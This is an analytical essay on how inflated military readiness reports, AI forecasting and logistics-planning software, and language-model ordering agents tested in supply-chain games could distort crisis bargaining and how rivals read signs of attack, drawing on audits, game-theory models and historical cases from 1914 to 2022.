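An assessment that tracks only a military's resources can overstate how much its ability to carry out missions has improved. GAO distinguishes resource readiness, which measures personnel, equipment, supplies and training, from mission capability, which measures whether a unit can do what it was designed to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that resource readiness improved in 10 of the 19 mission areas GAO reviewed for fiscal 2017 to 2019, while mission capability improved in only five, all of them on land.

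Congress now receives less information about why commanders overrule readiness scores. Until December 2024, the law required a summary of every upgrade or downgrade, including the commander's reasons. The current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires only the total number of each, by service.

### Why false reports are common

In 2023 an American armoured brigade deployed to Europe to help deter Russia. When it left, it handed over 117 Bradley fighting vehicles and reported that 96 of them were fully mission capable. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found that a later joint inspection had judged all 117 unfit for use. One vehicle listed as fully mission capable had 36 faults.

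The brigade's commander told the auditors that most of the Bradleys could "run, shoot, and communicate", which he considered enough. The inspectors used a stricter standard, so the finding does not mean that all 117 vehicles were immobile. But the reports gave the impression that the Bradleys would not need extensive repairs, and the Army had to take 97 replacements from its stocks in Germany for the next unit. It keeps those stocks partly so that troops arriving in a crisis can collect working equipment. By July 2025 it had repaired only 51 of the original vehicles to its maintenance standard.

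*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study for the US Army War College, argues that false reporting was routine in the US Army because officers were given more tasks than they could complete. A 2002 study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. It was seldom acceptable to admit that a task was undone, so officers chose which tasks to do properly and reported the rest as done.

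The same habits extended to reports on equipment. One captain said that his unit had reported 90 per cent of its vehicles as working "for months and months", although he believed they would all break down if anyone told him to move them the next day. He thought this did no harm, because the number didn't matter and only filled a box on a slide.

Wong and Gerras based their study on discussions with scores of officers and some civilians. This is enough to show that false reporting was familiar at many levels, but not to estimate what share of reports was false. Many of their examples concern training and paperwork, and the officers said they took more care with reports that mattered. One described reports of enemy contact and casualties as timely and accurate, and another was careful with anything a senior commander would use. Some commanders do report bad news. A DoD Inspector General review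 of the Army's 31 active brigade combat teams found that their commanders had identified and reported shortages of equipment, spare parts and personnel.

Many recipients allow for the inflation. Officers on the Army staff in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they knew the data were wrong, often because they had once sent in such data themselves. This helps, but it is a crude safeguard, because an experienced officer who treats a reported 90 per cent as 75 still cannot tell which units reported honestly.

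### What AI would learn from these records

RAND's *Risk Management of Strategic Readiness* finds that the Pentagon has abundant readiness data but struggles to turn them into timely assessments, because it is unsure of their quality and lacks tools to analyse them. AI tools could forecast readiness, estimate missing entries and draft summaries for senior leaders, but better analysis would not by itself make the data more accurate.

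The best-known forecasting project is the Readiness Decision Impact Model. Defense One's *Data and DOD's pivot from 'fight tonight'* (2021) describes it as a predictive tool that the Pentagon was developing with the Marine Corps. In *New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness*, Myers (2022) gives the example of estimating how a longer deployment for a squadron now would affect its maintenance in two years (three in the article's online summary). The tool could draw on several databases and produce in minutes an estimate that might take staff weeks. Myers does not say whether the tool uses machine learning.

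In December 2022, officials planned to have a version for aviation maintenance ready the following spring and hoped the tool would eventually inform all Pentagon decisions. Its current status is unclear, and the Congressional Research Service's description of the readiness system as of September 2026 mentions neither the model nor a successor. Demand for such forecasts is still likely to continue, because the U.S. Code's *Readiness reporting system* section requires the system to include predicted changes in resources, force posture and the ability to perform missions.

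A model trained on inflated readiness reports will overstate readiness too. Suppose an army has 100 battalions, of which 60 are ready, and half of the 40 unready ones report that they are ready. The records will then show 80 ready battalions, and a model that predicts the reports perfectly will overstate the true number by a third. If its developers test it on other reports from the same army, it will appear perfectly accurate. Surprise inspections of a few dozen battalions would probably expose the problem, but more reports of the same kind would not.

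The model may also give weight to figures that nobody meant to be important. The captain with the unreliable vehicles thought his number was harmless because no one would act on it. But once the number is in a database and a model is trained on it, it may affect which brigade goes to a crisis. Staff officers who know how units report can discount a slide, but they have less sense of which parts to distrust in a forecast that combines hundreds of databases. Inaccurate reporting is also old enough to affect decades of records. A 1970 Army War College study, which Wong and Gerras cite, called it "rampant throughout the Army".

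Filling in missing data creates another upward bias if the units in the worst condition are the least likely to report. Suppose 40 of 50 companies report that 90 per cent of their vehicles work. The other ten are too busy with breakdowns to report, and only 60 per cent of their vehicles work. Software that replaces the missing reports with the average of the others will show 90 per cent for the whole force, when the true figure is 84. The display will also look complete, so its users won't know to contact the ten companies that didn't report.

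Personnel records have similar weaknesses. GAO found in 2024 that the Navy could not determine the extent of its gaps in skills and experience because its crewing data were unreliable. The Navy also did not track how many sailors were assigned to a ship but unavailable for duty because of illness or temporary work elsewhere. Software that counted assigned sailors would therefore overstate how many were available for duty. As of February 2026, the Navy still had to act on GAO's recommendations about the crewing data.

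Summaries remove detail even when every entry is correct. A commander who answers "qualified yes" must describe the shortfall, and that description may be the most useful part of the report. A short AI-written summary could keep the "yes" and drop the shortfall, which matters more when the reader has no time to open the original.

AI could also make readiness reports more honest. A program could compare a battalion's reported readiness of 90 per cent with its spare parts orders, fuel use and vehicle mileage, then flag any mismatch for inspection. Wong and Gerras recommend replacing many of the signatures the Army demands from officers with sampling and auditing. Automatic records could reduce the workload that encourages false reports. Automated checks would work best for equipment. Training is much harder to assess because its quality varies so much, as Kimberly Jackson, then the Pentagon's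 deputy assistant secretary for force readiness, acknowledged to Military Times.

### Afghan and Russian forces

American officers also rated the Afghan and Iraqi forces they trained, which gave them a reason to show progress. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that ratings fell when his unit arrived and rose again as it prepared to leave. This pattern made each unit's tour look like a success. A model trained on ratings from several such rotations could treat the rise during each tour as real improvement and forecast that a partner force would be ready by the end of the next one.

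A June 2010 audit by the US inspector general for Afghanistan (SIGAR) found that the rating system then in use had overstated Afghan units' abilities, and that even top-rated units had not shown that they could sustain independent operations. John Sopko, who later led the office, said in July 2021 that the US military had repeatedly changed its measures in ways that made success easier to show. The Afghan forces collapsed the next month. The ratings were at most one reason, and SIGAR later judged the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors the most important factor. Still, the episode shows that inflated assessments can persist for years under close outside scrutiny.

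Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a popular example of the same failure, but the evidence is weaker. Photographs of abandoned vehicles, accounts from captured soldiers and statements by Western officials suggested that many Russian units were short of people, supplies or working equipment. Commanders may well have hidden some of these shortages from their superiors. But no public Russian audit compares what units reported with what inspectors found, as the Bradley audit did.

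It is harder still to show that false readiness reports influenced Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. US officials said in March 2022 that his advisers were misinforming him about how the war was going, but by then the invasion had already begun. Russian leaders also seem to have badly misjudged Ukraine's will to resist, and accurate figures about Russian trucks would not have corrected that. The case was probably a failure of human reporting, but it is uncertain whether that failure contributed to the decision to invade, and AI had no known role.

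### How overconfidence can rule out a deal

War is destructive, so two states should usually both prefer some peaceful division of whatever they dispute. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that they sometimes fail to find one partly because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. His model also shows how large a mistake about strength must be before it can prevent a peaceful settlement.

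Let states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A thinks it would win a war with probability p, while B puts A's chance at q. War would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, both measured as shares of the prize. A expects p − a from fighting and will not accept less in a deal. B expects to keep 1 − q − b, so it will concede at most q + b. A deal that both prefer to war exists only if

p − q ≤ a + b

Suppose war would cost each side 0.08, and A's readiness reports lead it to put its chance of winning at 0.70, while B puts A's chance at 0.50. A demands at least 0.62 and B concedes at most 0.58, so no peaceful deal satisfies both. If A's estimate were 0.55, it would accept 0.47 or more, and both sides would prefer any division that gave A between 0.47 and 0.58 to war.

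With these costs, a deal exists as long as A's estimate is no more than 0.16 above B's. Whether a readiness error can create a larger gap depends on how the size of each force affects the chance of victory. Suppose A's chance is x²/(x² + y²), where x and y are the two sides' usable forces. If the forces are equal and B knows it, A would have to overstate its own by about 39 per cent before a deal became impossible. That is a large error, but in the battalion example above, a fairly modest rate of false reports produced an error of 33 per cent.

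Smaller errors can have the same effect if both governments make them. If each side overstates its own forces by 20 per cent and counts the other's correctly, A puts its chance of winning at 0.59 and B puts A's chance at 0.41. With a difference of 0.18, there is again no deal. This is a reason to worry if several armies adopt readiness software at once and their officers have similar reasons to inflate reports.

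B may realise that A is wrong but be unable to convince it, because A would expect B to belittle A's forces during a negotiation whatever the truth was. B could reveal how it knows that A's vehicles do not work, but that might expose a spy or help A repair the vehicles.

### When a state thinks it is getting weaker

In the simplest version of the model, underestimating present strength is less dangerous because it could leave a state with a bad bargain instead of a war. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.40 while B puts it at 0.50, A will accept as little as 0.32 and B will concede as much as 0.58. The range of possible deals grows, although A may give away more than it needs to.

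A forecast of decline is more dangerous because it can persuade a government that it will soon lose its chance to act. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem, since a rival that is growing stronger cannot commit now to being generous later. Suppose the prize yields a tenth of its value this year and the rest afterwards. A has a 0.60 chance of winning all of it in a war now, which gives A an expected payoff of 0.52 after costs. Its readiness software forecasts that this chance will fall to 0.30 by next year.

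If A waits, B can give it at most 0.10 this year. Next year B only needs to offer what A could then get by fighting over the remaining 0.90, which is 0.30 × 0.90 − 0.08, or 0.19. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.29 to A, and war now looks better. But if the forecast is wrong and A's chance of winning would stay at 0.60, A could get 0.46 next year. Peace could then be worth up to 0.56, and A would have no reason to attack. The false forecast gives A a reason to attack, even though its forces are equally strong in both cases.

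These numbers assume a steep fall that A cannot prevent. Most readiness problems are easier to fix, and a government that expects its trucks to fail will normally buy parts before it considers a war. The argument is stronger when repairs would take years, when a rival is rearming quickly, or when sanctions have cut off supplies. A forecast several years ahead could make such a decline seem more certain than it is.

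A state could also respond with less drastic steps that still add tension. A commander who believes that only half of an air force can fly may disperse the usable aircraft so that one strike cannot destroy them all. The government may also put the remaining crews on higher alert to make up for the supposed loss. Both steps seem much more likely than an attack, because leaders can order them quickly and reverse them later. But they use up fuel and flying hours and leave crews with less rest. Herrera explains that intense operations over long periods consume readiness, so a false warning that a force is wearing out could lead to actions that reduce its readiness.

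### Whether leaders act on readiness figures

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic but argue that leaders go to war for political reasons, and there is good evidence for this view. Military Times notes that politics or ethics often come first in decisions about deploying troops. Jackson herself said that the Readiness Decision Impact Model "might not change a decision", and presented it mainly as a way to see trade-offs and limit damage to future readiness. If leaders have already decided, a better or worse grade may affect only how they prepare.

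But in the bargaining model, political motives change how much a readiness error matters. Suppose A's leader expects a war to bring domestic support, which reduces A's net cost from 0.08 to 0.02. The two sides' estimates can then differ by only 0.10 before a deal becomes impossible, so a smaller overestimate of A's forces is enough to prevent one. If the leader instead expects strong opposition at home, which raises A's cost to 0.20, the estimates can differ by 0.28. Readiness errors are most likely to decide the outcome when political motives leave a leader nearly undecided between war and a deal.

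The objection is more persuasive against the fear of a closing window. Leaders who distrust a grade of current readiness have even more reason to distrust a forecast for two years from now, and starting a war because of one would be extraordinary. A forecast would probably influence them only if there were other evidence of decline, such as a rival's growing fleet or a failing economy. It might then strengthen the case of advisers who already wanted to act.

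Readiness figures have a clearer influence on slower decisions. According to Herrera, Congress frequently uses them when setting defence funding. The Bradley case shows how a bad assessment can leave an army unprepared for repairs and drawing on its crisis stocks. Earlier readiness errors may therefore affect which forces are available when a confrontation begins, even if the leaders handling it never look at a readiness grade.

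Leaders' political preferences can also affect which figures they believe. The colonel who described the changing ratings of partner forces said that officers reviewed them with the commanding general every 90 days, and that "everyone wanted to believe what they wanted to believe". A leader who wants to fight may accept an optimistic forecast with few questions but send a pessimistic one back for checking.

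## How logistics planning software moves stocks and forces

A commander who hears that a brigade is short of ammunition will usually send it more. Software increasingly helps staff decide how much to send, from which depot and by what route. A rival can watch the trucks and ships carrying a mistaken shipment, whereas a wrong readiness grade may stay inside a headquarters.

Logistics planning has three linked tasks: forecasting how much fuel, ammunition and food each unit will use, deciding where to keep those supplies before anyone needs them, and choosing the roads, ships and aircraft to carry them. In *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics*, Aguirre (2026), a US Army captain, describes how AI could help with each. Models could simulate consumption during an amphibious landing so that planners know what to store nearby, and other tools could combine threat reports, terrain data and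 weather forecasts to steer convoys away from ambushes.

### What the software minimises

Planners can write placement and routing as a single problem. Let x_ij be the tonnes that move from depot i to depot j, and c_ij the cost of moving one tonne between them. Let s_j be the stock at depot j after the move and D_j the demand there, which nobody knows in advance. A typical objective is then

minimise Σ c_ij x_ij + π × Σ E[max(0, D_j − s_j)]

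The first sum is the transport cost. The second is the expected shortage, which is the average unmet need across possible demands. The penalty π (pi) converts each missing tonne into money. A battalion's lack of shells has no market price, so somebody has to choose π, and a commander who fears running out will choose a high value. Real planners also add limits on trucks, roads and storage.

This formula doesn't account for how a movement looks to a rival. It treats two convoys that carry the same load over the same distance by road as equal, even if one drives towards a disputed border and the other away from it.

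A recent research model takes more account of the enemy but has a similar gap. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that assigns 20 military assets to five bases in the Indo-Pacific before a conflict. It scores each plan by multiplying readiness by geographic coverage and dividing by the logarithm of the cost. One version includes a rival that observes where the assets go, but this rival uses the information only to choose targets and cannot mobilise out of fear.

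### Two depots and a border

Suppose an army has 1,000 tonnes of ammunition at a rear depot and can move some of it to a forward depot 30 kilometres from a disputed border. Moving a tonne costs $200. Next month the troops at the border will need 100 tonnes if it stays quiet, 400 if there is a skirmish and 1,000 if there is heavy fighting. The software estimates the chances of these at 90, 8 and 2 per cent. Ammunition still at the rear depot would arrive too late.

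The troops will certainly use the first 100 tonnes. They have a 10 per cent chance of needing the next 300 and a 2 per cent chance of needing the last 600. Moving a tonne forward is worthwhile if the penalty multiplied by the chance that the troops need that tonne is more than $200. With a penalty of $5,000, the software sends the middle 300 tonnes, which each save an expected $500, but not the last 600, which each save an expected $100.

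Adding a signalling cost of $350 for every tonne above the usual 100 at the forward depot raises the cost of each extra tonne from $200 to $550. The signalling cost represents the risk that the rival mistakes the build-up for preparation to attack.

| Penalty per missing tonne | Forward stock without signalling cost | Forward stock with signalling cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
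| $5,000 | 400 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| $20,000 | 1,000 tonnes | 400 tonnes |

With a higher shortage penalty, the software sends more ammunition towards the border. The signalling cost prevents much of this build-up, and at the middle value of the shortage penalty it prevents all of it.

Adding such a term is technically easy. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on placing relief supplies before a storm, adds a penalty for storing goods where the storm may hit. A larger penalty moves the stock farther from the storm's path. But analysts can estimate that path from past storms, whereas the $350 in the example is invented. Any real figure would be hard to defend because it would depend on how likely the rival is to react and how much harm would follow. Still, leaving the term out is the same as setting it to zero, which is also a guess, and probably a poor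 one near a disputed border.

Some governments may want the rival to notice supplies moving forward. The Marine Corps Association's *The Role of Logistics in Deterrence* argues that a robust supply network signals credible capability to an adversary and commitment to allies. A planner who agreed would set the software to treat signalling as a benefit instead of a penalty, and it would move more ammunition forward.

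The example also treats the chance of war as fixed, although the shipment may change it. Suppose the penalty is $5,000 and the rival answers the first 300 extra tonnes by reinforcing its own side of the border. Staff then raise the chance of heavy fighting from 2 to 5 per cent. Each of the last 600 tonnes now saves an expected $250, so the software recommends moving those as well. If a faulty forecast had put the chance at 5 per cent from the start, the software would have recommended sending all 1,000 tonnes to the border at once, without any action by the rival.

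### Why small changes in demand become large orders

Shipments can also surge when demand has hardly changed. In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more at each level of a supply chain from the consumer back to the factory, so a small change in consumption becomes a large change in factory orders. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, trace the name to executives at Procter & Gamble, who noticed that parents bought nappies at a fairly constant rate while orders from shops and wholesalers swung widely.

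The same researchers worked out how large the effect is in a simple case. In *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, published in 2000, they considered a shop that forecasts demand with a moving average and orders enough each period to reach a target stock. If demand in each period is independent of demand in the others, then

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

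Here L is the lead time (how long an order takes to arrive) and p is the number of past periods in the average. If both are four weeks, the factor is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

The result follows from the ordering rule, applied here to a fuel depot instead of a shop. Each week the depot replaces what its units used and adjusts its target stock, which is L times average weekly demand over the last p weeks. As the newest week replaces the oldest in the average, the target changes by L/p times the difference between their demands. The order is therefore (1 + L/p) times last week's demand, minus L/p times the demand from the week that dropped out. The two demands are independent, so the variance of the order is [(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)²] times the variance of demand, which expands to the expression above.

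With L = p = 4, the depot orders twice last week's demand minus the demand from five weeks ago. Suppose units normally use 100 tonnes of fuel a week but use 110 in one unusual week. The depot orders 120 tonnes the following week and 90 tonnes four weeks after that. If a regional depot applies the same rule to those orders, it orders 140 tonnes, then 60 tonnes four weeks later, then 110 tonnes four weeks after that. Over many weeks, the variance of the regional depot's orders is 33 times that of the original demand. An outsider who watched only the regional depot might well think the army was preparing for something.

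The formula gives a minimum because many depots also hold safety stock and revise it as their forecast errors change, which adds variation. It also assumes that a depot can return surplus for free, although the researchers' simulations suggest that this assumption has little effect. Unreliable deliveries increase the variation further. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2017) extends the formula to cases where the lead time varies and the depot has to forecast it too. Suppose weekly demand averages 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 20, and the four-week lead time has a standard deviation of one week. If the depot averages its last four lead times, the factor rises from 5 to about 8. Lead times would probably vary by more than a week once an enemy began attacking ports.

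A depot with a fixed target stock would avoid the effect, since it would order exactly what its units used. Averaging over 12 weeks instead of four would cut the factor to about 1.9. In war, either change would make the depot slower to respond when consumption really jumped.

Human behaviour adds to the swings. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need because they expect the supplier to ration stock by order size. A quartermaster who hears that artillery shells are running low has the same reason to request twice as many as the unit needs.

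### Language models in supply-chain games

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read written warnings that an ordinary ordering formula could not use. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested them in simulated supply chains, often in versions of the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. In the game, four players run a supply chain from a shop back to a factory. Each player sees mainly their own stock and orders, deliveries take time, and both spare stock and unfilled orders cost money. These games involved commercial goods, but army depots face the same delays and partial information.

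The models can do well on average. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with more than 100 students in 12 university classes. A supply chain run by the small model Qwen-3 4B cost 77 per cent less than the student teams' chains, and one run by GPT-5 mini cost 33 per cent less.

But the results varied greatly between identical games. Over 30 runs, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 and its worst was 8,644. When Long and colleagues held customer demand constant in games run by Qwen-3 4B, orders still differed between runs, and the differences were larger closer to the factory and in later weeks. Asking the model up to 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer did not help. They concluded that the models lacked a stable ordering policy, so more samples reproduced the same poor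 reasoning.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found even larger differences with newer small models. Four agents ran a supply chain for 12 rounds while customer demand stayed near 12 units. In one test, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three rounds. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna faced identical customer demand and the same fire, yet the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of demand in one run and 134 times in the other. The experiment used only three demand patterns per condition, so it is weak evidence of how a particular model responds to a fire, but it shows how far two runs under identical conditions can diverge. If an army's depots ordered this way, its own staff might be unable to reproduce a sudden surge in orders, let alone explain it to a rival.

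Amar also found that calls to the models sometimes failed, and that the game software at first treated each failure as a decision to order nothing. A military system with the same fault would make a network problem look like a change in demand.

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether language models amplify swings in demand under ordinary conditions. In Amar's games, the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, largely because the models ordered nothing for several rounds and then ordered a lot at once. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran each of their set-ups 32 times with DeepSeek and GPT models, and report that order variance increased by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain. But in a November 2026 experiment with four newer models, orders varied less than customer demand at every level when nothing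 unusual happened.

That experiment is the most relevant to a crisis because it tested how the models respond to a warning that may be false. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, put a port between the factory and an importer. On day 11 the agents learned of a 50 per cent chance that a typhoon would close the port. On day 15 an update either raised this to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30 per cent. The port then either closed for three days from day 17 or stayed open. The researchers' benchmark was a simple rule in which only the importer stocked up, by the amount it could expect to lose.

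| Who placed the orders | Extra units ordered when the warning worsened | Average effect of warnings on total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

Three of the four models ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as the rule did. In those chains, even the retailer and wholesaler stocked up, although neither received goods directly through the port. The agents placed most of the extra orders during the first, 50 per cent warning and could not cancel them when the storm turned away. There were only ten demand patterns, so the higher costs for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse with warnings on all ten.

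Sonnet's chain lost the most, even though Opus ordered more during the warning. The Sonnet agents gave little weight to goods already in transit and kept ordering while the port was closed. Their wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled. In a military chain, units far from the threat could similarly empty the depot that most needed its supplies.

Joo and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort with a single prompt, so more reasoning or a different prompt might produce less extreme orders. Their result fits an earlier simulation of drug shortages, *ShortageSim* (2025). Joo and colleagues report that early alerts in that simulation more than doubled stockpiling by language-model buyers, while total supply stayed largely unchanged.

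Some fixes work. When Long and colleagues capped each agent's spending, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 22 per cent and its worst result by 45 per cent. Further training on the results of the whole chain helped even more. But the chain performed worse than the untrained model when each level was trained only on its own costs, a warning for armed forces whose services each buy and tune their own software. In Jiang and colleagues' games, the median variance of orders fell for all four models when every level could see the others' stock. Armies could share stock data in the same way, though secrecy and damaged communications would make this harder in a crisis.

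### How an efficient plan can narrow choices

An efficient plan uses every train and ship, so it leaves little spare capacity for changes. The usual example is July and August 1914. European general staffs had spent years writing railway timetables to carry millions of soldiers to their frontiers. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that these plans largely caused the First World War. Each army feared that it would be the last to assemble, and no staff could easily stop mobilizing halfway.

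Two episodes support this view. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, at first wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, as a limited warning. Russia's generals objected that they had no workable plan for this and that improvising one would disrupt a later general mobilisation. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II believed for a few hours that Britain might keep France out of the war, and asked to send the whole German army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The year before, the German staff had stopped updating its plan for a main deployment in the east. Its remaining plan required capturing the Belgian city of Liège within days, so German mobilisation led almost directly to an invasion.

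Many historians reject Taylor's conclusion. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders deliberately risked or sought a European war. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg argued that political leaders in Russia and Germany chose general mobilisation knowing that it would probably mean war. The schedules could also be stopped. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled a general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July and approved it again the next day. Hermann von Staab, a German general who had worked on the railways, later insisted that most of the army could have been turned east.

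The objections seem right about why the war began. The timetables did not make anyone want war, and generals had written them to suit strategies they already favoured. Even so, in the last days of peace, two rulers or their ministers asked for a less drastic option, and their staffs told them none was ready.

Modern software can produce a new deployment plan in hours, while military staffs in 1914 needed months. A government could ask for a plan that reinforces one island and leaves the border alone, and see the costs the same day. But a new plan does not bring back ships that have already sailed, and Norris and colleagues likewise treat early placement as costly and slow to reverse.

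Software can also narrow a commander's choices by showing only some plans. Norris and colleagues' design shows the three highest-scoring placements by default, each with a short explanation. If the scoring doesn't penalise placements that could alarm an adversary, the least alarming plan may rank tenth and not be shown. In automated mode, the software carries out the top plan itself, subject to limits such as base capacity and permission to fly over other countries.

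### Systems on trial and in use

Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reported in August that US Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, was testing Manifest, a planning tool that its developer, Tagup, calls a "logistics decision engine". Planners there now search several databases and build a spreadsheet to check whether a deployed unit has what it needs, which can take days. The command wants to know whether Manifest can gather the data and compare courses of action within hours, with estimates for readiness, cost and operational risk. Operational risk could include a rival's reaction, but the command did not say so.

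Manifest contains data on more than 16 million parts and 4 million vendors. Tagup says that using Manifest in Marine medical logistics cut purchasing costs by 25 per cent and the amount of materiel handled by 30 per cent without harming readiness. The company's chief executive, Jon Garrity, told Defense One that headquarters used to plan for a whole theatre without detailed records, such as those of every maintenance action on every vehicle, and that the software can now use them. That should make plans more accurate if the records are good, but it also means that errors in maintenance logs can now affect decisions about where to send supplies across the Pacific.

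Other contracts suggest demand for such tools is growing. DEFCON AI announced a five-year, $115 million prototype agreement with the Marine Corps in June 2026, and a Marine colonel said the service needed to "predictively forecast sustainment requirements". According to Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its partners hired two companies to help make logistics decisions "proactive" instead of reactive. Proactive logistics means moving supplies based on a forecast, before any unit has asked for them, so a wrong forecast can start a shipment.

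Aguirre names two generative AI tools for the Army, Thunderforge and Stormbreaker, which simulate several courses of action and recommend how to arrange supplies. She argues for wider adoption but gives no test results. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026), Robert Mantz, who leads the Pentagon's research on logistics under attack, linked AI more directly to decisions about fighting. He said it should help a commander judge whether there are enough supplies to begin the next operation. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, said in the same article that the service still had to work out how to ensure commanders could trust the data.

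These accounts describe software that advises planners, and none describes a language model placing orders on its own. The supply-chain games are therefore a warning about a step the US military does not appear to have taken. Much less is public about China. There seem to be no published test results showing how well the AI in Chinese military logistics forecasts demand or how much authority commanders give it.

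### How better logistics could calm a crisis

Good logistics may also give leaders more time. The Marine Corps Association's article examined 52 crisis deployments. Forces took an average of about 15 days to reach regions that already had personnel, infrastructure and stored supplies, compared with about 49 days elsewhere. A government that thinks it must have troops in place within 60 days would have to decide by day 11 with the slower deployment, but could keep negotiating until day 45 with the faster one. The article uses the figures to argue for deterrence, but the extra 34 days could matter just as much for diplomacy, which Russian and German leaders in 1914 felt they had no time for.

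Spreading stocks over many sites can also reduce the temptation to strike first. In Norris and colleagues' simulation, readiness fell by 57 per cent when a simple policy filled the most valuable bases first and the enemy targeted those bases. An army with supplies in many places would lose less in a surprise attack, so its leaders would have less reason to move early and a rival would gain less by attacking. In *Battlefield Algorithm*, DeJesus (2025) similarly describes stored equipment as a buffer against disruption by an adversary.

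Accurate forecasts could reduce movements. If Tagup's 30 per cent reduction held more widely, there would be fewer convoys to misread. Software that shared stock levels between depots could also dampen the bullwhip effect, as it did in the games.

Faster deployment also gives the rival less warning. A neighbour that used to have seven weeks to respond to an American build-up might have only two, and its generals could conclude that they must mobilise at the first sign of movement. The danger depends largely on when the supplies move. If a government builds up stocks over several quiet years, and perhaps announces them, it gains the extra time without a sudden surge. If software recommends sending the same 1,000 tonnes to the border in a week once a crisis has begun, the government gains a similar advantage, but it moves the supplies when the rival is watching most closely.

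## How rival states read supplies and maintenance as signs of attack

A government that sees 1,000 tonnes of ammunition arrive near its border has to guess why. Its analysts usually can't see the other army's planning software, or the setting that made the shipment look worthwhile, so they look at the trucks and ask whether an army preparing to attack would send them.

### Why analysts watch supplies

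A few leaders can keep a decision to attack secret, but the soldiers who carry it out need fuel, food, working vehicles and doctors. Analysts therefore list the warning indicators they would expect before an attack, learn what is normal for each, and look for changes. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961) expected dependable military signs to become fewer as missiles grew in importance, but judged that physical preparations could still give some warning.

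The value of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it if an attack is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if one isn't. The ratio is high for a sign that seldom appears without an attack, but low for tanks near a border, because armies also send them there for exercises and threats.

Expensive preparations are often worth much more in a war than in a bluff. Suppose a stock of medical supplies costs an army $10 million. The government would value the supplies at $50 million in a war, but at only $3 million in a bluff, which they would make slightly more convincing, so it would buy them only if it expected to fight.

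That reasoning assumes somebody compared the cost with the government's aims, but planning software can order an expensive movement without any such comparison. In the earlier ammunition example, the software sent all 1,000 tonnes forward because planners had set a high penalty for shortages, even though it put the chance of heavy fighting at 2 per cent. An observer who took the expense as a sign that the government meant to attack would have been wrong.

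### Blood supplies near Ukraine

Reuters reported on 28 January 2022 that Russia had moved blood supplies and other medical materials close to Ukraine, citing three US officials. By then Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near the border, but it denied planning to invade. The troops could have been there to extract concessions. The blood supplies were harder to explain that way, because refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks and an army that sends them forward but does not fight will probably waste them.

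Ben Hodges, a retired US general, told Reuters that the blood did not guarantee an attack, but that Russia would not attack without it. This means analysts would have learned more from a lack of blood than they did from its presence. Suppose an army moves blood before 95 per cent of attacks and during 20 per cent of bluffs, and analysts start with a 30 per cent chance of attack. Finding blood raises that chance to about 67 per cent, while establishing that there is none lowers it to about 3 per cent.

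Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Hanna Maliar, denied the Reuters report the next day. Russia invaded on 24 February, 27 days after Reuters published it. Red blood cells can be stored for longer than that.

Russia's movement of blood was an informative sign, but it is hard to say how informative. US officials had much other intelligence about the invasion, and there is no public count of how often Russia had moved blood for exercises that ended peacefully. People also remember this case because the invasion happened. AI had no known part in moving the blood or in interpreting the movement.

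### The Soviet search for signs of attack

Four decades earlier, Soviet intelligence had looked for the same sign in the West through a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". According to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, an institute of the KGB, the Soviet security service, began work in 1979 on ways to detect a Western first strike early. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB chairman Yuri Andropov launched RYAN at a secret conference in May 1981.

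The programme became more urgent in February 1983, when the KGB ordered its offices in NATO countries to keep a permanent watch for signs of attack. Fischer's *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* links the urgency to the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. The missiles could reach their targets in under ten minutes, so Soviet leaders wanted to learn of an attack before it began.

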